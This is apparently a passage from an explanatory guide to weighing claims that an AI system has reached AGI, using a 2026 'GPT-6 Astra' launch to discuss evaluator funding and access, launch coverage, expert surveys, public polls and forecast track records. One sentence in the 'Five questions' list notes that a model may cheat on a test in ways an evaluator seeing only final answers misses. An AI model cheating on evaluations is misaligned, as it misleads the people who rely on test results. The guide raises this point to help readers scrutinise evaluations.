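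A calculation shows how much a motive might weaken a result as evidence. Suppose an AGI claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone tests it, and two evaluators differ only in how often they report success. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Evaluator | Reports success if the claim is true | Reports success if it is false | Chance the claim is true after a reported success | Chance it is true after a reported failure |
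|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Benefits from success | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

A report of success from the biased evaluator still raises the probability from 50% to 76%, so ignoring it would be a mistake. A report of failure from that evaluator is more convincing than one from a neutral one, because it goes against the evaluator's interest. The low score Epoch reported for o3 is an example, since it embarrassed the company that had paid for the test. ARC Prize's statement that a high score on its own benchmark isn't proof of AGI is a weaker example, because it also leaves room for the foundation to make another benchmark.

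Motives matter most when nobody can check the result. If anyone can rerun a test, an evaluator should rerun it instead of arguing about who paid for the original. If the test questions are secret and the model is no longer available, readers have to rely on the tester's honesty and judgement, and funding is one of the few clues they have.

### Five questions to ask

1. Did the evaluator disclose its funding before anyone complained? Epoch failed this test over FrontierMath in 2024 and does much better now.
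2. Who could see the questions, the answers and the model's full output? A company that has the answers can tune a model to them, and an evaluator who sees only final answers may miss cheating.
3. Can the company delay, edit or block the report? If it can, readers should suspect that less flattering results went unpublished.
4. How much of the evaluator's income would disappear if the funder left? One client among many has less influence than a donor who provides nearly everything.
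5. Has anyone with the opposite interest got the same result? A rival company that confirms a score is better evidence than any conflict-of-interest policy.

METR and Marcus are a useful pair to compare using these questions. METR thinks AI systems will probably become able to do most of what people can do, and wants to warn people early about the danger. Marcus thinks companies regularly exaggerate what their systems can do.

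| Question | METR on time horizons | Marcus on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Names many donors and acknowledges free access to models | Sources of income are well known, but not the amounts |
| Access | Sometimes gets models early; saw Sol's raw reasoning | None before release |
| Right to publish | OpenAI had to approve the report on Sol | Needs nobody's approval |
| Share of income | No cash from AI companies; value of the free access not stated | Depends partly on readers and audiences; share not public |
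| Confirmed by the other side | Outsiders have reanalysed its data, but not timed new people on the same tasks | Brundage accepted the terms of their bet, but the judges haven't ruled |

METR's funding gives little reason to doubt its raw measurements. Its dependence on companies for access is a bigger concern, especially because it might leave things out of a report that a company has to approve. The best check on the time horizons would be for someone who expects slow progress to choose new tasks, time a new group of people on them and see whether the trend holds.

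Marcus doesn't face that pressure, so he can publish a failure on the day he finds it. But he had no results of his own when he predicted that Astra would struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. An evaluator can use his prediction to help decide what to test, and then count both Astra's successes and its failures.

Each has also published something that goes against their leaning. METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which is awkward for anyone warning that AI is about to transform software development. Marcus praised Apple's puzzle study but admitted that many people also make mistakes on one of its puzzles.

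## Publishing the verdict and how it is received

Most readers will see only a headline about an evaluation or a sentence quoted from it, so they can get the wrong idea even if the evaluator ran every test properly. A verdict should therefore be short and include the conditions under which it holds.

### What to write down

A published verdict needs to include the claim, the definition of AGI, the main evidence, the evaluator's confidence, and a result that would change the conclusion. AGI Society included much of this in its assessment of Astra, which quoted both executives and gave both ARC-AGI-3 scores.

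Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, published a verdict sooner, the morning after the launch. He separates claims the evidence supports, such as a big advance in using computers, from those it doesn't, such as superiority at most valuable work. He also points out that Brockman was making a claim about history, not reporting a test result. But his verdict is "Proto-AGI", a label with no agreed threshold, so nobody could show that Astra isn't proto-AGI or say whether GPT-5 already was.

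Here is a model verdict of about 100 words:

> **GPT-6 Astra, 5 December 2026.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there." He gave no definition, so this verdict uses OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra almost certainly falls short (95% confidence). It is very good at learning unfamiliar games, scoring 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it. But it fully completed only 34.2% of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and nobody has shown that it can do most physical work. This verdict would be reversed if Astra beat professionals in a wage-weighted test of many occupations.

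The verdict names Brockman because OpenAI never announced that it had built AGI. It gives both scores in one sentence so that anyone who copies the sentence includes both.

The 95% confidence depends mainly on counting physical work, since jobs people can do entirely from home account for less than half of American wages. Someone who thinks the charter covers only computer work should be less confident, perhaps 75%, because nobody has published professionals' scores on Agents' Last Exam. The answer would be yes under the definition Chen and his colleagues proposed in *Nature*. An evaluator with more space should add a line for each rival definition.

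### How reporters cover a launch

AI companies often brief selected reporters under embargo, giving them material early if they promise not to publish before a set time. The reporters then have time to read the details and call outside experts. But the company chooses which reporters get early access, and the experts may not have used the model.

OpenAI also had trouble publishing its launch post for Astra, which it had planned for 2 p.m. Eastern time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of Forlini's report, says that the company shared the link at 3:32 p.m. and readers got an error message. Altman shared it again at 3:50, but the page did not work properly until about an hour later.

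Some outlets published less than two hours after that. 李 (2026) reported in a Chinese headline, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, that Astra had got nearly full marks on the "AGI test". The article also converted the model's price of $10 per million input tokens into about 6.7 billion yuan instead of about 67 yuan. According to the summary of *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, but the launch post makes no such claim.

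Reporters can cover a launch quickly without relying on the company. The day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the French trade publication LeMagIT led with results from two independent testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. According to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026), neither firm saw a major advance overall, though Astra did well at programming and hallucinated much less.

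Four English-language outlets took longer to publish and asked different questions. The last was Live Science, whose article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* came out five weeks after the launch.

| Outlet | Published | Main question | Outside voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 6 September, after earlier launch stories | Where did the 99.9% come from? | ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis, Stanford researchers |
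| Information Age | 7 September | Does the evidence support "the AGI era"? | Two Australian academics |
| Scientific American | 17 September | What does "AGI" mean? | Two early AGI researchers and a Google vice president |
| Live Science | 8 October | Has Astra demonstrated general intelligence? | Independent researchers and benchmark makers |

The choice of experts affected each article's message. Information Age ran the headline "Experts disagree" and quoted two experts, both of whom disagreed with Brockman. Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Johnson called the dispute "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". For Scientific American, Musser spoke to people who had spent years trying to build general intelligence or arguing about what it is, and they mostly disagreed with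 one another about the definition. A reader of only Information Age would probably conclude that experts reject the claim, while a reader of Scientific American would conclude that the answer depends on how AGI is defined.

Live Science had the most time to prepare its article, but opened by saying that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". This is a poor description of the best-known result, the 99.9%, which depended on the harness rather than on a search for a better prompt. Live Science also restricted the article to members, so fewer people could read it than the free launch-day stories.

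Reporters could help readers by asking each expert which definition they are using and whether they have tried the model, as Goertzel had.

### How the 99.9% spread

OpenAI's own launch table first compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores were not directly comparable. The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch story. A follow-up about the AGI claim then built on this mistake by saying that Astra had matched humans.

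ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so a reporter could have found the problem that evening. The New Stack printed the two scores side by side the next day. The Next Web did so on 6 September and admitted that its earlier stories had left out the harness. It also gave the fair comparison, and still called the improvement "an enormous jump".

This was a good correction because it named the outlet's own articles and kept the part of the finding that was right, but it mistakenly gave the score in OpenAI's post as 99.99%. Some readers of the first two articles won't see a correction in a third, so an outlet should also add a note to the originals.

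### Who gets early access

Marcus complained on launch day that enthusiasts had got an advance look at Astra and sceptics hadn't. He called this "a sound marketing strategy" that often misleads people, and predicted that the early enthusiasm would fade, as he thinks it has after other launches.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra featured praise from companies that had already tried the model, including the makers of the coding agent Devin, who were adding it to their product that day. These companies know a lot about the model, but they also sell things that depend on it.

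ARC Prize also had early access, though, and it published the lower score and said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. So OpenAI didn't limit access to people who would offer only praise. A commenter under Marcus's post was still suspicious because this was the second time ARC Prize had praise for OpenAI ready on launch day.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have tallied who got access and what they later said. A company that wanted to answer Marcus could give a few known critics the model a week early, without reserving the right to approve what they write.

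### Is this coverage typical?

No study of the Astra coverage seems to exist yet, but older research suggests that company announcements often determine what the press covers. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets, all published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covers only one country, before chatbots became popular, and it doesn't measure how many articles were wrong.

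Health reporting offers better evidence on how exaggeration spreads. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a press release exaggerated its health advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. Reporters might exaggerate more about some subjects regardless of the press release, so the press releases may not account for the whole difference. But the pattern fits the Astra case, where OpenAI left a caveat out of its table and many reporters also omitted it.

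### What experts believe

The survey that people cite most often against AGI claims is now dated. In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 researchers whether "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, contrasted this result with optimistic statements from company leaders.

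The AAAI question included no date, and "current approaches" meant those of early 2025. Developers have since changed how they train models, so a respondent could have been right even if Astra is AGI. The survey also shows that researchers can doubt AGI without opposing research on it. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, though 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company developed.

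In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. This sounds much more optimistic than AAAI's results, but the two are compatible, because a researcher can think both that AGI is inevitable and that it will need new methods. Respondents to this survey also weren't asked when AGI would arrive.

When surveys ask for a date, the answers depend heavily on wording. A 2023 survey, with a sample of 2,778 according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median answer as 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The 2023 survey also asked researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation,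 which sounds like almost the same event, but the median answer was 2116.

The best recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) about a commercial system that meets two conditions:

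- It outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Superforecasters gave 2047. The definition is unusually exact, although a footnote in the same post gives a stricter one based on top human performance.

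The question asks panelists to predict what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as asking when AGI will exist. The institute had earlier reported answers to a similar question as if they were ordinary probabilities, and changed its wording after a complaint. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also gives an example of how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

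Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. A group of forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 20 years earlier than the panel's date, even though the definition is stricter in most respects. Epoch AI describes typical participants as junior AI professionals who already expected human-level AI by 2040.

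Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, gave Barfield a similar explanation for the split between companies and universities. He suggested that people who believe strongly in present methods are more likely to join the companies using them. If so, the opinions of company staff partly reflect who chose to work there, even if everyone is sincere.

The panel answered before Astra came out, and no comparable survey since then seems to have asked experts whether AGI has arrived.

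### What the public believes

No major poll seems to have asked the public whether AGI has arrived, or whom they would trust to say so. Pollsters have asked about related subjects, but those answers are a poor substitute.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, people chose between four options. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and another 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%, the top of Hendrix's range.

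Quinnipiac also asked adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said they had a lot of trust, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. This suggests that many Americans would doubt an executive who announced AGI, but it doesn't show whom they would believe instead. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though that question was about safety rather than AGI.

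In summer 2026, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with their own and with that of 13 public figures. Among the public figures and the respondents themselves, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was rated above AI more often than below it. But someone can think that AI is smarter than a politician without believing that it has the full range of human abilities.

A pollster who asked directly about AGI would have to define it. In April 2026, YouGov found that only 34% of Americans, and 41% among people who used AI every day, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". "AGI" may be no better known. It would be better for the pollster to avoid the abbreviation and ask whether AI can now do nearly any mental task as well as a typical adult, then ask whose word on this people would trust.

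### How people receive a critique

Sceptical findings spread quickly too, often without their qualifications. The AAAI respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. zohaibahd turned this into advice about strategy in the headline *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, but a researcher could easily think that more computing power won't be enough and is still worth buying. Many people likewise cited Apple's study of four puzzles as proof that AI can't reason at all.

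Supporters of AGI claims often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, as Forrester's analysts did with Marcus. Some sceptics treat continuing disagreement as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that if Astra had crossed the threshold, people would have stopped arguing. This doesn't follow, because someone who thinks AGI arrived with the first language models and someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

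Critics are sometimes treated badly too. Marcus says that his campaign for combining neural networks with symbolic methods has often met "exceptional hostility". This is his own account, but Dreyfus described similar treatment after he attacked AI research in the 1960s, recalling that colleagues in the field "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Critics can also be unfair. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher in Germany, told Barfield that company leaders warn about dangerous AI to make people depend on them. Some may do this, but the accusation doesn't show that their warnings are false.

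Critiques have sometimes led to deep funding cuts, as the ALPAC and Lighthill reports did, but in both cases the funders had asked for the assessment. There is no good evidence that an investor or lawmaker has acted on a critique of Astra. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target in December, but that could have many causes.

### Checking who was right before

Readers can't repeat most tests, but they can check whether the people they listen to have been right in the past. This is possible only if a prediction includes a date and an outcome that both sides would recognize, and many famous statements about AI include neither.

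The table includes the forecast, reported in 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, that OpenAI would have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. OpenAI executives also said they were 80% of the way there.

| Prediction | Made | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun: a model trained only on text, however powerful, will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | January 2022 | Wrong; chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
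| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Wrong by most definitions |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: his company and its partners will solve a Millennium Prize problem within 12 to 18 months | January 2025 | Wrong, but OpenAI solved one about two months after the deadline |
| Dario Amodei: AGI "could come as early as 2026" | By March 2025 | Can't be scored, because "could" allows any outcome |
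| LeCun: just scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI | February 2025 | Can't be scored, because it has no date |
| ARC Prize: people will keep beating AI at learning games in few actions | August 2025 | Wrong; Astra beat the human baseline on most levels |
| OpenAI executives: an internal AGI system by the end of 2026 | September 2026 | Due in less than four weeks; no public test |

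Both sides have made bad predictions. Musk and Hassabis expected too much too soon, while LeCun and ARC Prize underestimated progress. Hassabis was close, since OpenAI's internal model solved his problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

Marcus was right about 2025, but he had chosen the easier side. Someone who predicts every year that AGI won't arrive will be wrong at most once, and will be right many times without knowing anything about AI. His bet with Brundage is a better test because it has named tasks and a deadline. Choosing different predictions could also make either side look better, so a fair record has to include all of a person's predictions.

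Organized forecasts avoid this problem because the organizers record every answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did better in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, their median prediction was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their views on benchmarks are therefore worth hearing, but predicting next year's scores is much easier than predicting AGI.

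The expert panel's newer forecasts already look too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

> Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

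The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026, so an expert who said 81% scores 0.04 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

One question proves little, and a question about whether something will happen by a distant date favours optimists at first. If the date is 2040, optimists can be proved right as soon as the event happens, but sceptics have to wait until 2040. Questions with short deadlines are fairer, and a good record needs dozens of them.

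Evaluators should keep the same kind of record for their own verdicts. The model verdict on Astra gives 95% confidence that it falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. If a wage-weighted test later shows that Astra met the definition, that verdict will score 0.90, which is close to the worst possible score, and readers should trust the evaluator's next verdict less.
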